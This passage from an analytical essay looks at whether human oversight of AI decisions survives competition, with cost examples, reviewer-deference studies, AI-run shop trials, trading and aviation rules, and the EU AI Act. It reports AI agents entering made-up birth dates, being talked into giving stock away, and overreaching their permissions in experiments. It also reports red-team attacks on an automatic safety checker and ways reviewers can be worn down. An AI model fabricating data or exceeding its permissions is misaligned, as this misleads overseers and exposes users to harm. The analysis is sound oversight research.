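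The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions make unchecked work look worse than it usually is. Only verified AI work adds to output in its production equation, but software that decides 98% of claims correctly does a lot of useful work even if no one checks it. The model also treats each task as either affordable to check or not, whereas real firms can check a sample. Its core version takes the verification budget as given, though that budget determines whether a firm keeps its reviewers.

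### A break-even rule

The missing budget depends on the borne share, the fraction of the harm caused by an organization's errors that the organization itself pays for. Review pays the firm when

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × loss per error × borne share > cost of review

The left side is the most that a profit-seeking firm would pay for one review.

Suppose a company decides 10,000 insurance claims a day. Its software gets 2% of them wrong, and human review of every claim reduces this to 1%. Each error costs $1,000 in total, whoever pays, and each review costs $5. Review prevents 100 errors a day, so it saves society $100,000 and costs $50,000.

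But the company profits from review only if it bears more than half of the loss. If it bears 25%, a $5 review saves it only $2.50. Dropping review would then raise its profit by $25,000 a day and cost everyone else $75,000 a day. A rival with the same software and no reviewers could charge $2.50 less per claim and earn the same profit as the company does with review. This is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

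An expected penalty of more than $2.50 per unreviewed decision would make review profitable again. If inspectors checked only one decision in 100, the fine for each unreviewed decision they found would have to exceed $250. A regulator could instead charge the company a little over $250 for every error, on top of what it already pays. Because 100 reviews prevent one error, this charge would give the company the same incentive to review. It would also reward the company for finding cheaper ways to avoid errors.

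A cheaper option is to review only doubtful claims. Suppose the software can pick out 2,000 claims a day that contain 160 of the 200 errors. Reviewing just those would cost $10,000 and, if reviewers still caught half the errors, would prevent 80 of them. Even if the company bore only 25% of the losses from errors, it would avoid $20,000 in losses, so it would keep this kind of review without any penalty. Society does better too, because reviewing the other 8,000 claims costs $40,000 and prevents only $20,000 in losses. These gains depend on how well the software's confidence scores predict its errors, because reviewers would not see the worst mistakes if the software scored them as its most certain decisions.

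Better software weakens the case for review even if the company bears every loss. If reviewers always catch half the errors, they stop being worth $5 per claim once the software's error rate falls below 1%. Dropping review at that point would be what society should want, at least as far as the cost of errors goes. So a decline in human review is not in itself evidence that competition has done harm.

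The average loss can also be misleading. Suppose one error in 100,000 costs $200 million. This adds $2,000 to the average loss per error and triples the value of review, if reviewers catch such errors as often as others. At 200 errors a day, such an error would occur about once every 500 working days. A manager who dropped review and then went a year without one would probably conclude that the reviewers had been a waste of money.

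### Delay

Waiting for a reviewer can also drive away customers. If a one-day wait loses one claimant in 1,000, and each would have brought in $2,000 in future profit, the delay adds $2 to the cost of each review. The company would then need to bear 70% of the losses, rather than 50%, for review to be profitable.

The wait for human review grows quickly as reviewers get busier. In the textbook model of a queue with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait is the time per check multiplied by b/(1 − b), where b is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. If each check takes five minutes on average, a case waits an average of 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes at 95%. An AI agent that needed approval for 40 steps in a row, with a 20-minute wait for each, would spend more than 13 hours waiting. Its firm would have good reason to approve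 the agent's plan and not review each step.

Firms can avoid much of this delay where they can undo mistakes. An insurer can send out a refusal at once, review it the next day and reverse it if necessary, but it can't reverse a payment to a fraudster who has since disappeared.

Catalini and colleagues instead count the delay until an error is discovered, because whoever approved the work is responsible for it throughout. This makes sense for investments, but it probably overstates the cost of checking routine claims, since a reviewer can compare the file with the policy and then start the next one.

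### How the cost of each standard grows

Human review of every decision is one way to meet the standard of control. The other standards also cost money, but mostly when something goes wrong or someone objects. The table uses the same company without selective review. The figures for questions and appeals are assumptions, and the appeals figure excludes what the company pays when it loses an appeal.

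| Standard | Cost grows with | Daily amount | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, through approval of each decision | Decisions made | 10,000 reviews at $5 | $50,000 |
| Answerability | Questions asked | 200 replies at $30 | $6,000 |
| Contestability | Appeals lodged | 100 appeals at $80 | $8,000 |
| Outcome accountability | Harm done | 200 errors at $1,000 | $200,000 |

If the company handled ten times as many claims, all four costs would rise about tenfold, and it would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers instead of just over 100. If the software's error rate fell by half, the cost of harm would too, and there would probably be fewer questions and appeals, though some people dispute correct decisions. But reviewing every claim would still cost $50,000. So case-by-case approval gets more expensive relative to the other standards as AI gets better.

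Outcome accountability makes the company pay for a $200,000 loss that somebody suffers anyway. This makes it look like the most expensive standard by far, but it also gives the company a reason to reduce the loss. By reviewing the 2,000 doubtful claims, the company would cut its bill to $130,000, including the reviewers' pay. It would also gain more from escaping this standard than from escaping any of the others, if it could find a way.

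Control can cost less than this, because tracking and tracing do not require a person to approve each decision. Ten people who set the rules, test the software and read samples of its logs would cost about $4,800 a day at the reviewers' wage. That cost would depend more on how many products the company sold and how often its software changed than on the number of claims. Competition threatens this form of control much less than it threatens approval of every claim.

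### Whether people improve the result

The reviewers described so far always reduce errors, but real ones may not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse on decisions and better on creative work such as writing. It also tended to do better where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people.

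The AI systems in those experiments are now very old, and people often made the decision themselves with advice from the AI rather than checking a finished decision. Still, the pattern makes sense for reviewers too. An adjuster who is less accurate than the software will overturn some correct decisions. If review raised the error rate from 2% to 2.5%, the organization would lose money on review whatever share of the cost of errors it bore, and a law requiring review would harm claimants.

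Later research suggests that the effect depends on what people do and what the firm measures. Catalini and colleagues describe experiments by Ju and Aral (2025) in which people who worked with AI produced 50% more per worker and wrote better text, but their work became much more similar. That would be a success for a firm that measures the amount of work produced, but might not be for one that sells originality. Catalini and colleagues also cite a theoretical model by Athey and colleagues (2020), in which workers put less effort into finding relevant facts if they expect AI to make the decision. A firm may therefore do better by leaving the decision to people, even if the AI makes more accurate predictions.

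A cheaper option is to have a second AI system review the work of the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the system it checks, and that firms will mistake its approval for safety. They assume this problem is large but do not measure it. Even a poor AI reviewer can be worth its price, though. If it costs five cents per claim and catches a fifth of the errors, it saves $4 in losses per claim, so the company will want it even if it bears only a small share of the losses. The AI reviewer lowers the error rate to 1.6%. If human reviewers then catch half of the remaining errors, they save $8 per claim instead of $10. That is still more than the $5 they cost, so society benefits from keeping them, but the company now has to bear 62.5% of the losses before it will pay for them.

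### Businesses run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether an AI could run a business profitably. In the experiment, called Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while Andon Labs provided the equipment and human labor. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic later used newer models and required them to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Better models and stricter procedures reduced the shop's losses, as closer human supervision might also have done.

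The same kind of machine did worse among strangers who wanted to trick it. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked one into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that it also gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that seven vending machines had total sales of more than $14,000, before costs.

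Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI system Luna, opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000 and rent of $7,500 a month. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to cover its monthly costs. After five months, $60,000 of the budget remained, and revenue was well below the cost of running the AI. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also spent more than it took in during its first weeks. It took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, some of it on setup. The AI ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee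 thought that old orders had dropped out of the text the model could process at one time.

Both businesses also relied on more human help than "AI-run" suggests. The founders of Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and helped with the permits. A reporter whom Slashdot quotes wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026). A clerk sometimes ignored Luna's orders to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended, and told another reporter it was "almost like I'm running the store". AI management also slowed down purchases, because customers had to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they wanted to buy when the clerk could have sold it to them faster.

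The newest trial gave current models less to manage. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had three models each start five online businesses, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money by the end of that time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203. Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256. These losses exclude the cost of running the models.

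The trial was supposed to run without human help, but Astra sent 21 requests for it. Neon was the most independent and finished tasks that the other models passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. With only five businesses per model and three days of trading, a second trial could easily produce a different ranking. The false birth dates are more informative, because a person could catch that kind of error in seconds and it could get a real company into legal trouble.

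The most encouraging result comes from Skyfall AI, which set out to install an AI chief executive in businesses it bought. One of them doubled its revenue, but higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. The owner also still makes the most important decisions there, so the result is evidence for AI management under human direction.

None of these trials compared the same business with and without human review, so they did not measure the handicap that Kulveit and colleagues predict. A human manager might also have lost money in some of these businesses. Andon Labs is not neutral either. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", and the company promotes the idea of organizations that run without them. But because the company would have been glad to report a profit, its losses are good evidence that today's models cannot dependably run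 even a small shop on their own.

AI-run firms could also spread without taking customers from human-directed firms. In the trials, Fable's five businesses took in an average of about $140 each over three days, enough to pay for less than two and a half hours of a person's time at $60 an hour. If AI agents become slightly better at running such businesses, there could be a very large number of them too small to pay for any human attention. Human-directed firms would then make up a smaller share of all businesses.

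### Where human direction still pays

Human direction is most clearly profitable where decisions are few, mistakes are expensive and the firm bears the loss itself. The Stockholm café paid for all 3,000 gloves, so it bore the entire loss. Someone who spent ten minutes a week reading the order list would have cost about $10 and could have stopped the order. According to the Retail Owners Institute, Axel Backlund, the other co-founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks but that something "more strategic" might be missing. A person who decides what the shop should sell makes only a few decisions, and each one affects every sale.

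A firm that bears its own losses can still judge badly, though. The property company Zillow bought homes with its own money using an algorithm that overvalued them when the market shifted in 2021, and its home-buying business collapsed. Catalini and colleagues use this case to show how hidden errors can build up while the visible figures look good. A firm that underestimates its software's error rate will drop human review while review is still in its own interest.

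Customers may also pay for review. If claimants would pay $3 more for a claim that a person had checked, the company in the example would keep its reviewers even at a borne share of 25%, since $2.50 plus $3 is more than $5. This works only if customers can tell a real check from a fake one. Reviewers' corrections are also useful as training data, which gives the company another reason to pay for them. But Catalini and colleagues point out that the same data helps train the software to replace the reviewers, so this reason may not last.

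Whether review remains profitable depends largely on how fast its cost falls compared with how fast the software improves. Tools that cut a check from five minutes to two would reduce its cost to $2, and the company would keep its reviewers if it bore more than 20% of the loss from each error. If checks became twice as fast while the software and its reviewers both made half as many errors, the break-even share would still be 50%. The loss per error may also rise, because firms that trust their software tend to give it bigger decisions. If the same company let its software settle claims where each error caused a $10,000 loss, a $5 review would be profitable if the company bore more than 5% of that loss.

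## What happens to human control under competition

A firm usually gives up control of its AI systems in stages. At first people approve each decision. Later they watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, and eventually they only set its goals and review the overall results. Each change saves money, so competition pushes firms to make it. In principle, control could survive all these changes, because tracking and tracing do not require anyone to approve individual decisions. But it could also fail at the first stage, if the people who approve decisions stop reading them.

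### From approving decisions to reading totals

An adjuster who approves each insurance claim can respond to reasons that nobody wrote into the software, such as a household reporting its leak late because the owner was in the hospital. Tracking holds if she reads the file and can overrule the software. Tracing holds if she, or someone who helped design the process, understands what the software can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for it. The insurer with 10,000 claims a day needs more than 100 such adjusters.

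Monitoring saves most of their wages. Five people could watch the claims on a screen while the software issued the decisions. A claim would go by about every three seconds, so even if they divided the claims, each person would have only 14 seconds per claim, which is enough to notice a sudden jump in refusals but not to read about a hospital stay. Tracking now depends on whether a problem shows up on the screen and whether someone can stop the software before it does harm. Tracing is easy to satisfy on paper because the monitors have names and job descriptions, but they may know much less about the software than its designers do.

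If managers only set goals and review totals, the insurer needs almost nobody to look at claims. But errors that cancel out don't show up in totals. If the software wrongly refused 50 claims a day from one town and paid 50 fraudulent ones elsewhere, the refusal rate would stay the same. Tracking can still hold for broad reasons, such as a wish to be generous after a flood, as long as managers can put them into instructions and test whether payments change. It fails for any reason that neither the instructions nor the totals capture. Tracing is probably even harder, because a manager who never sees a claim has few chances to learn how the software goes wrong.

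Programmers have already moved partway along this path. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* places most software engineering at a level where a developer gives an agent a task with clear limits, stays close enough to interrupt, and judges the result largely by evidence the agent produces, such as passed tests. Delegating in this way need not mean less control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. A user who lets harmless commands run but stops a harmful one has more control than a user who approves every command without checking it.

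### How approval becomes a formality

A firm can also keep the approval step but lose the control it was meant to provide. The best measurements of this come from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking, because most commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so they seem to look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

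Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. They stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because they were the same throughout each session.

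People did better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where agents tried to do more than they should. Participants who had to approve the agent's actions as it worked let through 40% of the overreaching ones they saw. This is still a weak safeguard, but it shows that the rate at which people catch bad actions varies a great deal with the setting and is not always as low as 13.6%.

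Reviewers also defer to a system's answer even when they have the skill to reject it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. In a related study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a person, so part of the problem is deference to advice in general.

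The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones if a correction took extra work, or if they had a favorable view of AI. An insurer that makes its adjusters write a paragraph to overrule the software, but lets them agree with one click, should expect them to agree often, even when the software is wrong.

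More requests probably make these problems worse. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload had fallen. The study proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that developers look less closely at each request as the number in a session grows. This fits the decline Anthropic measured. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

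Poor review can also cost a firm more than it saves. The insurer's adjusters cost $5 per claim and save $10 if they catch half the errors. If they caught only 13.6%, they would save $2.72, and by the break-even rule even an insurer that bore every loss should dismiss them. Competition can therefore remove human approval in two steps: a firm under pressure gives each reviewer more cases, which makes the reviews worse, and then the reviews are no longer worth paying for. A manager who sees only the second step will wrongly conclude that human review never worked.

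### Whether people keep the skill to check

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage lasts beyond the session because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has to follow its plan, understand its tools and foresee the consequences of each action, usually while trying to do their own work. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it is well written. Because the agent now does the work, they also get less of the practice they need to recognize mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the better an automated system becomes, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

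Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signals from users, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even harder to check. A system might also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Weak oversight would then damage the system as well as the overseer. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility, not as something observed from start to finish.

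The evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner than the evidence for deference. The best-known field study, by Budzyń and colleagues, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. But critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) point out that the two groups of patients differed and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

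A Norwegian trial then found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 doctors' performance before, during and after a period with AI help. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian margin of error allows for a drop of up to 24% in the odds that an experienced doctor finds a polyp. The Polish estimate for adenomas is a 31% drop, with a margin from 11% to 47%. Both results would fit a moderate loss of skill, or a very small loss in Norway and a larger one in Poland.

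Short experiments show that using AI can worsen people's unaided work within minutes, though perhaps by reducing motivation more than skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, those given the assistant solved 71% of the last problems, and the others solved 77%. People who had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but they chose how to use it, so these groups may already have differed. People are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, but working with AI may make them less willing to struggle with a problem. That would make them worse reviewers,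 because reviewers are supposed to think hard about the cases that the software handles easily.

The bigger danger for an insurer may be adjusters who never learn to judge claims themselves. Someone who settled claims by hand for twenty years probably won't lose that judgment in a few months, but a person hired to confirm the software's decisions never develops it. In that case, human control would weaken gradually as experienced adjusters retire, and a study of current staff would miss most of the change.

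Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some of which would survive competition better than others. One is to plant known errors among the real cases and see whether reviewers catch them. If the insurer planted one false decision in every 100 claims, each reviewer would meet about one a day, and the total cost would rise by $500 a day from $50,000. After a month, the insurer could easily tell reviewers who catch half the errors from those who catch one in seven. A firm might pay for this voluntarily, because it would learn whether it was wasting the $50,000. A regulator could use the same test to check whether a standard survives in effect.

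Regular practice without the software costs more. If adjusters worked half as fast unaided, one such day every two weeks would use up about 5% of their time, or $2,500 a day for the whole team, and the benefit might not appear for years. A firm that did this alone would be at a disadvantage, so such practice probably needs a rule that also applies to its rivals.

### The person who takes the blame

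A reviewer who no longer controls anything can still be useful to the firm as someone to blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for it despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

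One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but years of automated flying had given them little practice for flying by hand in those conditions. The pattern also fits a 2018 case in Arizona, where a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

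Competition may not remove people altogether, because firms can use them as crumple zones. An employee who approves 900 refusals in an eight-hour day at $60 an hour costs the insurer 53 cents per refusal, compared with $5 for a real review. If a court or the public would blame that employee for a scandal, the insurer has bought protection cheaply. Nominal control might therefore outlast both real control, which costs much more, and open automation, which is riskier for the firm. Nominal control violates tracing, but a law that only requires a human to sign off would reward it.

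### Share trading

People once handled every order to buy or sell shares, by telephone or on the floor of an exchange. By 2010, a single trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second, so people could not approve each one. Some brokers also offered "naked" access, which let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name without even an automatic check. Customers who traded at high speed wanted to avoid the delay that checks caused.

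The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, ended this practice with the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which would add up to $720 million in two minutes. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must run these controls itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

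Firms had told the SEC that the added delay would make some trading strategies useless and drive small firms out of the market. The SEC accepted that small brokers might suffer and that some might merge, but answered that the ban applied to all brokers, so none could use naked access to gain speed over the others. It estimated the total cost for 1,375 brokers at $114 million to set up and $113 million a year to maintain, or a little over $80,000 per broker in each case. The rule therefore removed the competitive advantage of dropping a safeguard, at a cost most of the industry could easily afford.

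Knight Capital was subject to the rule in 2012 but still lacked the safeguard. The company handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) recounts that a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still held a disused function, which the new software accidentally activated when the market opened on August 1. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that counted the shares. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

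Knight's staff were watching the whole time. Before the market opened, the company's computers had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior employees then saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms. At the average pace of that morning, the unwanted trades would have passed $2 million in about a second. The engineers had no written plan for such an emergency. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too.

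In March, the chief executive had signed the yearly certificate without noticing that it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Nominal compliance can therefore make automatic safeguards ineffective, just as it can human ones. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which Knight bore itself, and the company merged with a rival the following year.

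European law has gone further since 2018 and requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all their open orders immediately. In both places, people have kept control by making decisions when they have time to think. A risk manager decides in advance how much the firm can afford to lose, and software enforces that limit in microseconds. Tracking holds for the firm's reason to limit its losses, but not for other reasons, such as fairness to other investors. Tracing holds only if someone understands the trading software and the controls, which apparently nobody at Knight did.

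### Two pilots

Airlines have strong financial reasons to shrink their cockpit crews. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless planes could save the industry about $35 billion a year. Better equipment has already eliminated three cockpit jobs, one after another. Long-distance airliners of the 1940s carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer besides the two pilots. New airliners stopped needing a flight engineer in the 1980s. Since then, cockpit crews have stayed at two pilots, the legal minimum for airline jets in Europe and the United States.

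As a modest next step, aircraft manufacturers have been interested in having one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot would need time to become fully alert after waking. The controls would also be unattended whenever the lone pilot used the toilet. Flying the whole route with one pilot would make these problems more serious.

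EASA then shelved its plans for reduced crews and turned to whether "smart cockpit" technology could make two-pilot flights safer. The two-pilot rule remains in force. It protects monitoring more than approval, because the autopilot does most of the flying. A second pilot does not guarantee skill, as flight 447 showed, so regulators also require pilots to pass regular simulator tests on handling emergencies, which every airline has to pay for. Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee AI agents to get this kind of practice.

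Speed explains much of why people stayed in the cockpit but stopped approving share orders. A person would take thousands of times longer to approve an order than the trade itself takes, while a second pilot adds a salary but does not slow down the plane. Regulators could not have required a person to approve every order without abolishing fast electronic trading. A rule that binds all competitors can't explain the difference alone, because both industries have one.

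The burden of proof also differed. An airline that wants to remove a pilot has to show beforehand that the flight will be just as safe. In trading, firms automated first, and the SEC wrote its rule after naked access had spread. Most companies that use AI agents today can, like the trading firms, remove an approval step without asking anyone. If a regulator objects later, the industry will already have based its prices on the savings.

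Visible failure helped in both cases. A plane crash is public, and independent investigators spend months looking for its causes. Knight's loss was obvious within the hour. Pilots are also organized, and because they are on the plane, they share an easily explained interest in safety with passengers. In a survey that accompanied the UBS estimate, 54% of people said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight.

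Insurance claims have few of these advantages. A wrongful refusal harms one household, which may never find out that it was wrongful, and no one investigates. Claims don't have to be settled in microseconds, so a rule requiring human review would be much easier to follow than it would have been in trading, but insurance lacks the pressure that would create such a rule and keep it working.

### Article 14

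The European Union has a general rule in Article 14 of its AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but the list does not mention home insurance claims.

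The text does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so monitoring or well-designed limits may satisfy it, in line with tracking and tracing. But it sets no minimum for the time overseers spend on each case or the share of errors they must catch. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell when to do so.

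These obligations are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2027, to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package, and the European Parliament and member states agreed to one in 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for the products.

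Supporters of the delay relied heavily on arguments about competitiveness. Mario Draghi had warned in his 2024 report on the European economy that regulation was holding back the continent's technology companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission expected the whole package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also made a more practical argument: the technical standards for compliance were late, which made it hard for companies to design systems that would meet them.

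The delay gives some support to the prediction that competition weakens the rules that protect oversight. European leaders worried about American and Chinese rivals, and lawmakers postponed a safeguard. They kept the duty of human oversight in the Act but moved its two starting dates back, by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for the products. If they postpone it again in 2027, when the standards should be ready, the competitive explanation will look much stronger. Until then, Article 14 remains in the Act but does not apply, and nobody can measure its effect.

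### Control without a person in every decision

Defenders of human control can accept most of this evidence and still think the standard will last. They can say that competition destroys only the approval of individual decisions, and that designers can still build tracking into a system through limits, tests and instructions. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners and found several ways of establishing trust in AI-assisted software, including statistical evidence and containment. They suggest that safeguards mainly need to fit the authority the AI has. For example, a system that can spend at most $30 needs less supervision than one that can spend everything in the account.

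Good limits are hard to write, however. Some participants in the experiment on overreaching agents wrote their own permission rules in advance. In a check on the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions during the work did. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, but the difference was in the same direction in the main analysis. Ordinary users find it hard to foresee what an agent might try. A firm can hire specialists to write the rules once for millions of decisions, which makes the design approach more promising for companies than for individuals.

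The other half of the defense is to let AI do the checking. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check that replaced most permission requests blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and it did as well at the end of a long session as at the beginning. Teams that used it also completed about 25% more code changes. If that difference is due to the check and not to the kind of team that adopts it, competition would favor this form of oversight over human approval. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users mostly chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

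Catalini and colleagues raise the standard objection, which is that the systems may share blind spots. This is especially likely if the same company built both from similar data. Suppose that each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses were independent, two checkers would both miss only 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. But if half of each checker's misses came from a blind spot common to all of them, two would miss about 5.3%, and ten would still miss 5%, because adding checkers of the same kind doesn't remove the common blind spot. For example, if an insurer's systems had all learned from claims in dry years, they would all give the same wrong answers after a flood.

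Anthropic's figures also cast doubt on whether people provide the independence that similar machines lack. The testers caught nearly 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check blocked, but only six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Because the testers were tired and clicking through requests, these results are a poor measure of what human judgment can add, but they fairly represent what a firm gets if it simply adds a person after the automatic check.

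Human attention is probably more useful when firms use it to test the automatic checker. An insurer could have its best adjusters study 100 approved and refused claims a day, without seeing the software's answer first, for about $500. If the error rate after automatic checking doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%, they would find about 64 errors in 20 working days instead of 32, a difference too large to be due to chance. Deliberate attacks find other weaknesses. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check this way, the check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither method would reliably reveal a very rare disaster, so firms still need hard limits on what the system can do. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

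This arrangement could satisfy tracking at a small fraction of the cost of universal review. Tracing would depend on a few people who understood both the system and its checker, and who got enough practice to maintain their judgment. Employing them would cost little relative to the value of the business they protected, but a firm under pressure could still cut them because nothing would go wrong immediately.

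Competition would also give firms a reason to make the checker less strict. A checker that stops more bad decisions usually stops more good ones too, and every false alarm takes time or loses a customer. A firm could loosen the checker a little each quarter, and its oversight would look the same from outside. Planted errors would reveal this just as well as they reveal inattentive reviewers, provided that someone other than the firm chose the errors and every competitor had to take the test.

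## What happens to answerability and contestability under competition

For the insurer with 10,000 claims a day, answerability and contestability are much cheaper than human review of every claim, because they cost money only when someone asks a question or objects. Both come after the decision, so a rival that ignored them would not decide claims any faster.

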